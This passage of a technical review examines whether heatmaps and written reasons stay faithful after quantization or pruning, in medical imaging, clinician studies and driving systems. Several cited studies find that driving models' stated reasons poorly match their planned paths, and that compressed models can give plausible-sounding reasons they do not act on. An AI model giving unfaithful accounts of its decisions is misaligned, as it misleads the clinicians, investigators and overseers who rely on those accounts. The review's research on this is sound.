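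Quantization to 3 bits changed the model's next-word probabilities most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols. Kim and colleagues found something similar in the reasons models gave for medical answers. Clinical terms made up 22.2% of the tokens but only 15.6% of the total difference in probabilities, while general wording accounted for most of the rest. A small difference at a clinical term can still matter more than a large one at "but", because changing a single drug name or symptom can make the whole reason wrong.

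## What is known in medicine, and how could a clinician be misled?

No published experiment seems to have measured how heatmaps from a quantized model affect clinicians' decisions. Indirect evidence comes from tests of medical heatmaps at full precision, a study of pruned models, a study of prediction flips in quantized mammography models, and experiments on how clinicians use explanations. These suggest that heatmaps are a weak safeguard even before compression, and that clinicians often fail to act when a bad heatmap should warn them.

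### How good are medical heatmaps before compression?

Keeping a quantized model's heatmaps close to the original model's helps only if the original heatmaps were good. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or pneumonia. They scored each map from 0 to 1 on how well it matched the area that experts had marked. For comparison, they also scored a network trained to locate the disease and a single fixed map, the average of the marked areas in earlier patients.

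| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Eight heatmap methods, worst to best | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.160 to 0.519 |
| The same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only one method, XRAI, was significantly better than the fixed map, which contains no information about the patient. Grad-CAM was no better than the fixed map on pneumothorax and was worse on pneumonia.

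Arun and colleagues then replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. A heatmap that explains the network should change beyond recognition. Five of the eight methods failed this test on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both. XRAI, which had located disease best, failed on both, so it was one of the methods least sensitive to what the network had learned.

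They also trained the same architecture twice and compared the two networks' maps. For pneumothorax, the average structural similarity ranged from 0.176 to 0.643, depending on the method. Separately trained networks can rely on different features, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But a hospital that replaces its model with an equally accurate one may see very different heatmaps, even if neither model is quantized.

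More recent results are not much better. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both models on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 findings at Stanford, radiologists had marked the most representative point for a benchmark by Saporta and colleagues (2022). The radiologists' point fell inside the reference outline of the finding 88.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the brightest point of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map and 38.1% for the transformer's.

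These averages hide large differences between diseases. The convolutional network's map found an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at the training hospital, but thickening of the lung lining only 5.3% of the time in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is easy to find because it is large and always in the same place.

Explaining a model's output can be even harder for three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 of the maps marked the slice that contained the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core.

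### Does a sensible heatmap mean a correct finding?

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps reveal a model's mistakes. They scored each map's concentration on the chest by dividing the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the image the chest takes up. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 96% of the heat, the score is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the whole image scores 1.

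Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false, depending on the model and hospital. Yet the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps had median scores between 1.55 and 1.67 for correct and false findings alike. At the training hospital, a randomly chosen correct finding had a higher score than a randomly chosen false one 48.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. The model's confidence was higher for the correct finding 64.6% of the time.

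In Hanoi, the same network's heatmaps carried some information, and the figure rose to 61.8%. At the training hospital, findings with heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, but in Hanoi this relationship reversed. An error detector calibrated at the training hospital therefore became worse in Hanoi when it used the heatmaps. Keeping only the more confident half of the Hanoi findings reduced the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it only to 50.3%.

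The reason is that a confident false finding usually rests on something in the chest that looks like disease. For the convolutional network, the link between heatmap and score is exact:

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW(z_c - b_c)$$

Here $M_c(u,v)$ is the map's value at position $(u,v)$ for the finding $c$, before Grad-CAM discards negative values. $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width, $z_c$ is the model's score for the finding, and $b_c$ is a constant. The map spreads the score over the image.

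As in the three-weight model, quantization could therefore change which areas the heat map highlights without changing the model's finding. For example, evidence could shift from the edge of the lung to the collarbone while the total evidence across the map stayed the same.

### Pruning, rare diseases and heatmaps

The closest large study of compression and medical heatmaps is about pruning, which removes weights, whereas quantization rounds them. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, in steps of 5% until only 5% of the weights remained. With three training runs for each setting, they evaluated 960 configurations.

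Both datasets are long-tailed, meaning a few conditions are common and many are rare. The chest X-ray training set has 44,625 images with no finding but only 88 of pneumomediastinum, which is air trapped in the middle of the chest. The skin training set has 10,944 images of ordinary moles and 203 of dermatofibroma, a benign growth.

The study compared four ways to choose which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. SNIP estimates how much each weight $\theta_i$ affects the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, using $|\theta_i \, \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta_i|$, and removes those with the least effect. GraSP is designed to keep the weights that help gradients flow through the network during training. Random pruning is the baseline.

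They compared Grad-CAM maps from the pruned and original models by measuring the overlap of their top 20% of pixels, as Rabbi and colleagues did for quantization. To test faithfulness, they masked the most important regions in 20 steps and measured how far the model's confidence fell.

| Pruning method | Training after pruning | Similarity to the original heatmap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
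| Magnitude | No | Almost unchanged at first, then a sudden collapse | Also collapses suddenly |
| SNIP | Yes | Declines gradually | Mostly steady |
| GraSP | Yes | Drops early, then levels off | Mostly steady |
| Random | No | Falls quickly and stays low | Falls quickly, almost to zero |

An explanation can change and still be faithful. GraSP's maps differed from the originals early on, but masking the regions they marked continued to lower the model's confidence.

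Predictions worsened most for rare conditions. With all four methods, rarer classes generally needed less pruning than common ones to lose a fifth of their average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks true cases above others. They also lost more when only 5% of the weights remained. Khalid and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that a network learns many overlapping ways to recognise a common disease but few for a rare one, so removing some weights harms recognition of the rare disease more.

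They found no such pattern in the heatmaps, where the pruning method mattered more than how common the disease was. This result is weak for the rarest diseases because the researchers computed the heatmap scores on only 500 images per dataset, keeping the diseases in their original proportions. Calcification of the aorta, the rarest condition in the chest test set, appears in 55 of 21,081 images, so a sample of 500 would contain about one such image.

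The study also can't show that SNIP and GraSP choose better weights to keep. Both methods pruned the network before its medical training, so the remaining weights could adapt. Magnitude and random pruning removed weights from the finished model, with no training afterwards. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but in their conclusions they mostly credit the way each method selects weights.

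#### Why the pruned heatmaps failed

Khalid and colleagues trace the failure to the gradients that Grad-CAM uses to weight the feature maps. After magnitude pruning removed 95% of the weights, 99% to 100% of these gradients were close to zero, compared with 28% to 66% in the original models. The same layer still produced activations, so the network was still responding to the image.

Gradient size alone can't explain why heatmaps become unfaithful after pruning. In DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays, 93.3% of gradients were near zero after GraSP pruning and 97.9% after random pruning, but only the heatmaps from the GraSP-pruned model stayed faithful. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor also doesn't change a heatmap once the software rescales its brightness.

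The last layer may be the real cause. Both architectures normally end by averaging each feature map and then applying a single linear layer. In such a network, Grad-CAM's gradient at the last feature maps is a weight from that linear layer divided by the number of positions in the map. Magnitude pruning used one size threshold for the whole network, so it could have removed almost the entire last layer if that layer's weights were smaller than those elsewhere.

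If so, this failure is unlikely to carry over to quantization, which normally gives each layer its own step size. But the two kinds of compression overlap at low precision, because 4-bit rounding can also turn many small weights into zero.

The difference between pruning before and after training may carry over to quantization. Post-training quantization, like magnitude pruning, changes a finished model, while quantization-aware training lets the weights adapt. Pruning's harm to the detection of rare diseases may also carry over if the model's scores for them are close to the threshold or depend on few weights. Both points are inferences, since Khalid and colleagues leave quantization to future work.

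### What quantization did to mammography models

Quantizing a medical classifier can change its outputs more than average accuracy suggests. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) trained four networks three times each to tell malignant from benign breast lesions, then converted their weights and activations to 8-bit integers. For each architecture, they compared 1,152 pairs of outputs from the original and quantized models. They counted an output as strongly changed if the cosine similarity between the two models' class probabilities fell below 0.8.

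| Network | Accuracy, full precision → INT8 | Strongly changed outputs | INT8 accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% → 66.5% | 10.7% | 30.1% |
| VGG-16 | 72.4% → 70.3% | 4.9% | 28.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5% → 68.5% | 18.3% | 44.5% |
| Vision transformer | 71.7% → 65.3% | 9.9% | 26.3% |

Wide ResNet-50 lost only one point of accuracy, but almost a fifth of its outputs changed strongly. Its new errors and corrections largely cancelled out, so a patient's result could change from malignant to benign with little effect on overall accuracy.

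Most of the strongly changed outputs were probably prediction flips, where the full-precision and quantized models gave different answers. When two models disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one is right, so their accuracies on those cases add up to 100%. For the vision transformer, accuracy on the strongly changed outputs averaged 74.5% at full precision and 25.5% after quantization across training runs.

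The damage also varied between training runs of the same architecture. In one version of the transformer, 94 of 384 outputs changed strongly, and in another, 4 did. A developer therefore can't rely on a good result from a similar model.

Angelakis found far fewer flips than Kotla and Gomez did when converting medical image classifiers that had been trained with simulated rounding. Kotla and Gomez converted ordinary models after training, which probably explains much of the difference. They did not compute heatmaps.

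### Do clinicians notice when an explanation is wrong?

In a large randomized experiment, heatmaps did not stop a biased model from misleading clinicians. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes the experiment, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their accuracy without AI was about 73%.

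| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points |
| Deliberately biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The small difference between the two biased conditions could be due to chance. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia. The clinicians mostly followed the model even though the heatmaps revealed its mistake.

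Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, found that clinicians do respond to the quality of an explanation, though not always to their benefit. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 cases, some with no explanation and others with a heatmap, a written explanation or both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, which allowed the researchers to sort the cases into four types:

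| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is wrong** | Helps to reveal the error | Makes the error convincing |
| **AI is right** | Casts doubt on a correct finding | Supports a correct finding |

When the heatmap's quality did not match the AI's correctness, participants were 4.9% less accurate than with no explanation. When the two matched, a heatmap combined with text improved accuracy by 4.3%.

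Text alone was more dangerous. When the AI was wrong but its written explanation was relatively good, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. They still liked written explanations best and heatmaps least. They thought the model was 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although the classifier was the same.

Convincing visual explanations can also make AI advice more influential without making people more critical of it. In another experiment, 220 US physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, explained either by a box marking the abnormality or by a typical example of the disease. When the advice was correct, physicians reached the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When the advice was wrong, they reached the right diagnosis 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples. They accepted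 advice with boxes more quickly whether it was right or wrong.

Some results are more encouraging. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which experts with heatmaps were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. The essay argues that heatmaps can be useful even if they cannot reliably reveal when a model depends on spurious cues. This is a fair reason to test heatmaps as decision aids, but the test would have to use the model and heatmaps that clinicians will use.

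The benefit of explanations may also be small. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but the last increase was not statistically significant.

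#### Written explanations from language models

Physicians can be at least as vulnerable to persuasive text. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When their own answer was wrong and the model's was right, they adopted the model's answer 77% of the time with a supporting citation and 34% without one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without one. Cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole effect.

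Experience may offer some protection against incorrect AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which experienced physicians resisted such advice better than lay people did. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, reports that radiologists performed best with step-by-step reasoning and were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when given lists of possible diagnoses. Some quantized language models gave less faithful reasons about health claims in tests by Wang and colleagues, but the experiments with physicians and radiologists did not compare levels of precision.

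In all of this work, clinicians had a chance to spot the problem because the advice or explanation conflicted with medical knowledge. They may have no way to spot an unfaithful heatmap that highlights plausible anatomy.

### A heatmap on the right anatomy for the wrong reason

A clinician could accept a wrong finding because the heatmap marks a plausible area, even if that area had little to do with the model's output. Studies have documented the parts of this failure well in full-precision models. In tests by Arun and colleagues, the heatmap method XRAI located disease best, but its maps changed too little when the network's weights were randomized.

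Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found another example in brain scans. They trained a network to identify three types of tumour, then trained a second version to produce consistent heatmaps when the scan was flipped or cropped. The heatmap's brightest point fell on the tumour 36.0% of the time in the second version, up from 27.2% in the first. Faithfulness did not clearly improve. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41.

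The network could also identify the tumour type without relying mainly on the tumour itself. Earlier research showed that other cues in this dataset, such as the choice of slice and the surrounding anatomy, are enough to predict the type. For pituitary tumours, both versions were more than 94% accurate, although the brightest point of the heat map was on the tumour less than 13% of the time. A training method that moved the heat onto the tumour would make the maps more reassuring, even if the network still used the other cues.

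In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, as in the sign-language experiment, the method with the neater map was less faithful. Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than that of a related method, HiResCAM, in one malignant case, but Grad-CAM had the better (lower) deletion score across the test set, 0.336 against 0.417. A radiologist choosing by eye could easily prefer HiResCAM.

Quantization may make this failure more common by making a model rely more on a cue outside the lesion while its heatmap still covers the lesion, but this is an inference. Only a faithfulness test on the quantized medical model could detect the problem, and the quantization studies that ran such tests, using deletion and insertion, used everyday photographs.

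### A changed heatmap beside a correct finding

Quantization could also leave a correct finding unchanged but move its heatmap somewhere implausible, leading the clinician to reject the finding. Kayser and colleagues provide the best evidence that people reject correct advice when the explanation is poor. In one of their cases, the AI correctly identified aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs), but its explanations were poor, and participants were less accurate with them than with no explanation. Across all cases where correct advice came with a relatively poor explanation, accuracy was 6.6% lower with heatmaps than with text, because people were more willing to doubt the AI.

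Most evidence for the technical part comes from outside medicine. Rabbi and colleagues measured large changes in some quantized models' heatmaps, but they used photographs of food and vehicles. Khalid and colleagues found that medical heatmaps shifted after pruning. Angelakis found little change in the built-in maps of quantized medical models, but the comparison was with a source model that already simulated the rounding. Nobody has connected the two parts by showing clinicians a correct finding with its heatmap before and after quantization.

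As a rough illustration, suppose a quantized model reports 1,000 correct findings and 10% of the heatmaps have moved to implausible places. If clinicians are 5 percentage points less accurate on those 100 cases, they will reject about five findings that they would otherwise have accepted. The 10% is invented. The 5 points come from the 4.9% loss in Kayser and colleagues' study, which also includes cases where a good heatmap accompanied wrong advice.

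The clinician would be wrong to reject the finding for this patient, but might be right to distrust the model. If the moved heatmap is faithful, the model's correct answer was based on the wrong part of the image, and the model may fail on other patients. The heatmap could also have moved because the explanation method is unstable, and the clinician cannot tell which happened.

### A heatmap from a model that is not in use

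A manufacturer might test its heatmaps on the full-precision model and then ship the quantized one. The device could compute new, untested heatmaps from the quantized model, or show the original model's heatmaps beside the quantized model's findings. In both cases, the clinician would reasonably assume that the manufacturer's tests apply to the product on the screen.

There is no documented case of a clinical product explaining a substitute model instead of the integer model it runs, so this remains an inference. Developers have a reason to do it, because integer models usually provide no gradients, and researchers already use substitutes. Kotla and Gomez note that an earlier study of explanation drift, on images of plant diseases, used a fake-quantized copy.

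The mammography results show how a heatmap from the full-precision original could mislead a radiologist. Suppose the original model classifies a mass as malignant and the quantized model classifies it as benign. A heatmap of the original's evidence for cancer would highlight the mass next to the label "benign", and an attentive radiologist might notice the contradiction. If the software instead showed the original's evidence for "benign", the heatmap would look consistent with the label, and the radiologist would see support for an answer that the original model did not give.

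An explanation can be matched with the wrong decision even when numerical differences are much smaller than those caused by quantization. Chapagai and colleagues found that slight differences in floating-point arithmetic between their training and analysis computers changed 0.18% of the transformer's decisions. They recomputed every output in the analysis environment so that each heatmap explained the decision shown with it.

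## What is known about explanations from compressed driving systems?

No published study seems to have measured attribution drift in a quantized driving perception system, or tested whether quantization makes a driving model's written reasons less faithful. Researchers have measured how quantization affects object detection and planned paths. Others have tested explanations from full-precision driving models and found that a model's stated reason often predicts the car's actions poorly.

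### Three uses of explanations

Engineers use explanations to find faults before release, such as a detector that recognises cyclists only by their reflective clothing. These explanations can take hours to compute and can run on any computer, and investigators reconstructing a crash also have time. The car needs to compute an explanation as it moves only for messages to a driver or remote operator. *DriveBLIP2* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2025) is a model for such messages. It marks the important objects in a scene and describes them in words to help the driver understand the car's decision. The researchers scored its text by similarity to reference explanations, which does not show whether the text is faithful.

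Engineers can debug a driving system or reconstruct a crash on a workstation, where they have more time than the car does while driving. The full-precision model is often the easiest to explain there, so they may explain it instead of the compressed model that ran in the car.

### What INT8 did to pedestrian and cyclist detection

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. In *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, Karjol and Hanna (2026) trained three detectors, one large and two small, on 70,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. One of the small detectors learned partly by imitating the large one (distillation). After training, they converted all three detectors to INT8.

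| Detector | Accuracy score, full precision → INT8 | Absolute loss | Relative loss | Correct share of reported objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.595 → 0.456 | 0.139 | 23.4% | 71.8% → 54.6% |
| Small | 0.533 → 0.502 | 0.031 | 5.8% | 63.3% → 65.3% |
| Small, distilled | 0.532 → 0.502 | 0.030 | 5.6% | 71.6% → 74.8% |

The accuracy score is mean average precision, which reflects both how many objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. The paper's headline losses of 23% and 5.6% are relative. On a scale from 0 to 100, the large detector lost 13.9 points and the distilled one lost 3.

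INT8 quantization damaged Karjol and Hanna's small detector almost equally whether or not it was trained with distillation, although they conclude that distillation protects against this damage. The benefit of distillation was fewer false alarms. They call this better-calibrated confidence, but they measured only how many detections were correct, not whether, for example, detections with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time.

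The study reports separate scores for pedestrians and cyclists only at full precision, so it does not show how many more of them the INT8 detectors missed. It used a desktop graphics card, not a car's computer, and it did not evaluate any explanations.

Quantization may reduce detection accuracy most for small objects, such as distant pedestrians in a camera image. Shin also quantized DETR, a transformer-based object detector, and tested it on 5,000 everyday photographs. Its overall score fell from 0.421 to 0.240, a relative loss of 42.9%, while its score for small objects fell by 77% to 85%.

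### One heatmap for each box

A classifier's heatmap explains one score for the whole image. A detector may report three pedestrians in an image, and each detection needs its own heatmap to show why the detector placed a box there and labeled its contents a pedestrian.

D-RISE adapts the RISE method to detectors. It covers random parts of the image, runs the detector on each altered copy and checks how closely any of the new boxes matches the original in position, class and confidence. The heatmap is a weighted sum:

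$$H = \sum_i w_i M_i$$

Here $M_i$ is 1 where copy $i$ leaves the image visible and 0 where the image is covered, and $w_i$ measures how closely the detection in that copy matches the original. Suppose there are only two copies. The first covers a pedestrian's legs and has $w_1 = 0.8$, and the second covers the head and has $w_2 = 0.3$. Each part gets the weight of the copy in which it is visible, so the head gets 0.8 and the legs get 0.3. This means the detector depends more on the head.

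Each heatmap explains one box, so a pedestrian the detector misses has no heatmap unless someone specifies the box to explain. If quantization makes a detection disappear, comparing heatmaps only for objects that both the original and quantized models detect will overlook the most dangerous change.

D-RISE needs many runs of the detector, which is too slow for video. Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024), in *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, introduced a shortcut called INCX:

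1. Compute a full D-RISE heatmap for each object in the first frame.
2. Run the detector on the next frame and use a tracking algorithm to match its boxes to the previous ones.
3. Shift and stretch each heatmap in the same way as its box.
4. Search for a small region of the new frame that is enough, by itself, for the detector to find the object again.

For example, if a box's centre moves from pixel 400 to pixel 406 and the box becomes 10% wider, a hot spot at pixel 410 moves to pixel 417, because its distance from the centre grows from 10 pixels to 11.

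This works if the object is rigid, does not rotate and stays visible, and if the detector relies on the same parts of it in each frame. Calderón-Peña and colleagues consider the assumptions about shape and rotation reasonable for driving. These assumptions fit a car ahead in the same lane better than a pedestrian with moving legs or a cyclist turning across the road. If the detector starts relying on the cyclist's shadow instead of the wheels, the shifted heatmap will still mark the wheels. The search in step 4 queries the detector again, but it shows only that the marked region is sufficient, not that the detector used it in the full image.

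The method is also slower than "real-time" suggests. Reported times on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, ranged from 1.06 to 38.84 seconds, compared with 40 to 277 seconds for D-RISE. The method was about 6 to 160 times faster than D-RISE. If these are times per frame, as the comparison with D-RISE suggests, even the fastest is ten times too slow for a camera that takes ten frames a second. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 15 metres in that time.

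INCX's faithfulness scores were usually close to those of D-RISE. One exception was a transformer-based detector on the nuScenes driving videos, where INCX had a worse deletion score (0.118 versus 0.030). The average correlation between the two methods' heatmaps ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, depending on the detector and dataset. An engineer using INCX to look for attribution drift would therefore have to separate the effect of quantization from INCX's own errors. Running D-RISE on selected frames of both the original and quantized models would be slower but avoid that problem.

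The nearest direct evidence on heatmap drift comes from the bicycle photographs in the study by Rabbi and colleagues. In their published example, the heatmaps of VGG19 and DenseNet161 stayed on the wheel and lower body at every precision, while EfficientNet-B0's spread out from the frame at 8 bits. These networks classified whole photographs and did not have to locate a small cyclist in traffic. The results are therefore a reason to test driving detectors, but they can't be used to estimate how much those detectors' heatmaps drift.

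### Do a driving model's stated reasons match its path?

Some newer driving models write a reason, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they plan a path. Researchers call them vision-language-action models. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, a vision-language model writes the reason in one sentence, and a second network, the action expert, plans the path using the vision-language model's internal state.

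Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models. They checked whether a model that stated a direction also planned a path ending on that side. They also edited the reason and measured how far the path moved, subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase. These are the results for two models, each on a different set of driving scenes:

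| | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Path ended on the stated side | 187 of 202 (93%) | 71 of 155 (46%) |
| Average shift after rewriting the decision | 0.20 m | 0.64 m |
| Average shift after deleting the reason | 0.45 m | 0.005 m |
| Average shift after blanking the cameras | 2.37 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's reasons usually agreed with its path, but changing the content of the reasons had little effect on the path. Both may follow from something else, such as the driving instruction AutoVLA receives. Alpamayo-1.5's path depended more on the content of its reasons, yet it ended on the side stated in the reason no more often than expected by chance. Some of those mismatches may be due to the measurement, because a car that nudges left around a truck on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started.

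A reason could be accurate even if editing the text has no effect, because the model might have responded to the pedestrian directly. Manalu and colleagues therefore also edited the camera images to remove the object the model had named. Encouragingly, the new reasons no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its statement from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

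Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found an even weaker link in models they trained themselves. Replacing the stated decision with a contradictory one from another scene lowered the planning score only from 92.56 to 92.39. A model trained without camera images or reasons scored 92.92, but one trained without information about the car's motion and route scored 54.56. The models planned mostly by continuing the car's current motion. This works well on ordinary roads, so good scores there are little evidence that the models detected a pedestrian.

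Models that drive better do not necessarily give better reasons. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The planned paths often improved even where an annotator judged that the reasons had not. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and a model's accuracy on these questions had no statistical correlation with the accuracy of its paths.

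### What happens when these models are compressed?

In models that write an explanation before they plan, a slow explanation delays the steering. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *FlashDrive* that Alpamayo 1.5 needed 717 milliseconds for each plan and spent 272 of them writing the explanation. They reduced the total to 151 milliseconds with several techniques, including quantizing the vision-language model to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. They left the action expert in 16-bit floating point because its output is more sensitive to numerical error.

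Li and colleagues therefore quantized the network that writes the reasons. Adding quantization to the other techniques changed the average path error by about a centimetre. In simulation, the version with all the techniques had fewer collisions than the original but was in the wrong lane more often. The researchers did not report whether the reasons changed or whether they still matched the path. The reasons average about 16 tokens, so one changed word, such as "left" for "right", can reverse the meaning.

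A survey, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), warns that a faster driving model may keep the performance gained from reasoning but lose the reasoning's faithfulness. A pruning experiment by Kim, Son and colleagues, *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), gives this concern some support. They removed 24% of Alpamayo-1.5's parameters with several methods. With one existing method, the model's score in simulated driving rose slightly, from 0.750 to 0.786, but its score for answering questions about driving scenes fell from 73.2 to 34.2, below the 37.6 it would have scored by always answering "yes". At one green light, the pruned model stated that there was no traffic light.

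Another version, pruned to preserve the model's usual reasons, assigned relatively high probability to the original model's sentences but scored only 30.2 on the questions. A compressed model may therefore still give familiar-sounding reasons after losing much of its understanding of the scene. Kim and colleagues' own method, which also protected the weights important for planning, kept the question score at 68.8. The questions measure understanding, not faithfulness, and quantization may not have the same effect as pruning. Wang and colleagues tested the faithfulness of quantized language models' reasons, but not on driving.

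### Replaying a crash with the wrong model

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist at dusk. The car was running an INT8 detector that reports an object to the braking system only if its confidence is at least 0.5. On a workstation, an investigator runs the full-precision model on a logged camera frame from when the cyclist was 25 metres ahead. The model detects the cyclist with a confidence of 0.61, and the heatmap marks the wheels and the rider.

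If the log contains only images and braking commands, the investigator may conclude that the detector worked and the braking system failed to respond. A log that also included the detector's output could show that the detector in the car gave the cyclist a confidence of 0.42, which was too low for the detection to be passed to the braking system.

| Possible conclusion | Does the replay support it? |
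|---|---|
| The image contained enough information to detect the cyclist. | Yes, for the full-precision model. |
| The car's detector gave a different result on this frame. | Yes, if the log includes its output. |
| Quantization caused the missed detection. | Not yet. The processor, software or image preparation may also have differed. |
| The car's detector relied on the wheels and rider. | No. The heatmap explains the full-precision model. |
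| The car would have stopped with the full-precision model. | No. The braking system was not part of the replay. |

The replay does not establish the last conclusion, because it tests only the detector on recorded images. Hard braking at 7 m/s² would stop a car from 50 km/h in about 14 metres, well short of the cyclist, but the replay does not show whether the braking system would have reacted to a confidence of 0.61 in a single frame, or how quickly.

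To explain what happened in the car, the investigator needs the exact INT8 file, the same software and the same type of processor, since INT8 results can differ between chips. The investigator first checks whether this setup reproduces the logged 0.42. Full-precision results can also vary. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) found tiny differences between two software backends when they ran the same small full-precision network, and INT8 removed them.

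Once the replay matches the log, the investigator could run the full-precision model with the same software, processor and image preparation to test whether quantization lowered the confidence. The investigator could then run D-RISE on the INT8 detector for the cyclist's box. Suppose the heatmap marks a lit shop window behind the cyclist, and covering the window lowers the confidence from 0.42 to 0.15. In that case, the deployed detector was relying heavily on the background, which the investigator would have had no reason to suspect from the full-precision heatmap.

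## Can a model be compressed so that its explanations survive?

Developers can preserve a compressed model's heatmaps to some extent. In pruned and distilled image models, extra training has brought the heatmaps most of the way back to the originals. There is less evidence for quantized models. One medical classifier kept its heatmaps almost unchanged when its developer converted it to INT8, but it had already adapted to rounding during training. Researchers have tested several other methods mainly for accuracy and file size. Even a model that learns to reproduce the old heatmaps may rely on something the heatmaps don't highlight.

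### Matching the original heatmaps

In 2020, Park and colleagues were the first to show that pruning and distillation change heatmaps, and the first to propose a remedy. Their original network, or teacher, was a VGG16 that recognised objects in everyday photographs. In the most extreme test, they distilled it into a student with an eighth as many channels in each layer. For the images each network classified correctly, they checked whether the brightest point of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the object's outline.

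| Network | Parameters | Mean average precision | Brightest point inside the object | Cosine similarity to the teacher's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 15.22 million | 91.83 | 80.21% | 1 |
| Student | 0.29 million | 76.91 | 67.26% | 0.563 |
| Student with map matching | 0.29 million | 80.86 | 79.12% | 0.842 |

Matching the teacher's maps recovered more than 90% of the loss in the fourth column. The student's accuracy changed along with its explanations, improving but remaining much lower than the teacher's. Only images that a network answered correctly count toward its score, so each network is scored on a somewhat different set of images.

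Pruning did less damage. The brightest point fell inside the object 75.43% of the time after Park and colleagues removed 97% of the individual connections, and 75.29% after they removed 70% of the channels. Matching raised these figures to 79.25% and 81.08%.

The remedy adds a penalty to the loss that the compressed network minimises during training:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum_{j} \left\| \hat{S}_j - \hat{T}_j \right\|, \qquad \hat{S}_j = \frac{S_j}{\|S_j\|}, \quad \hat{T}_j = \frac{T_j}{\|T_j\|}$$

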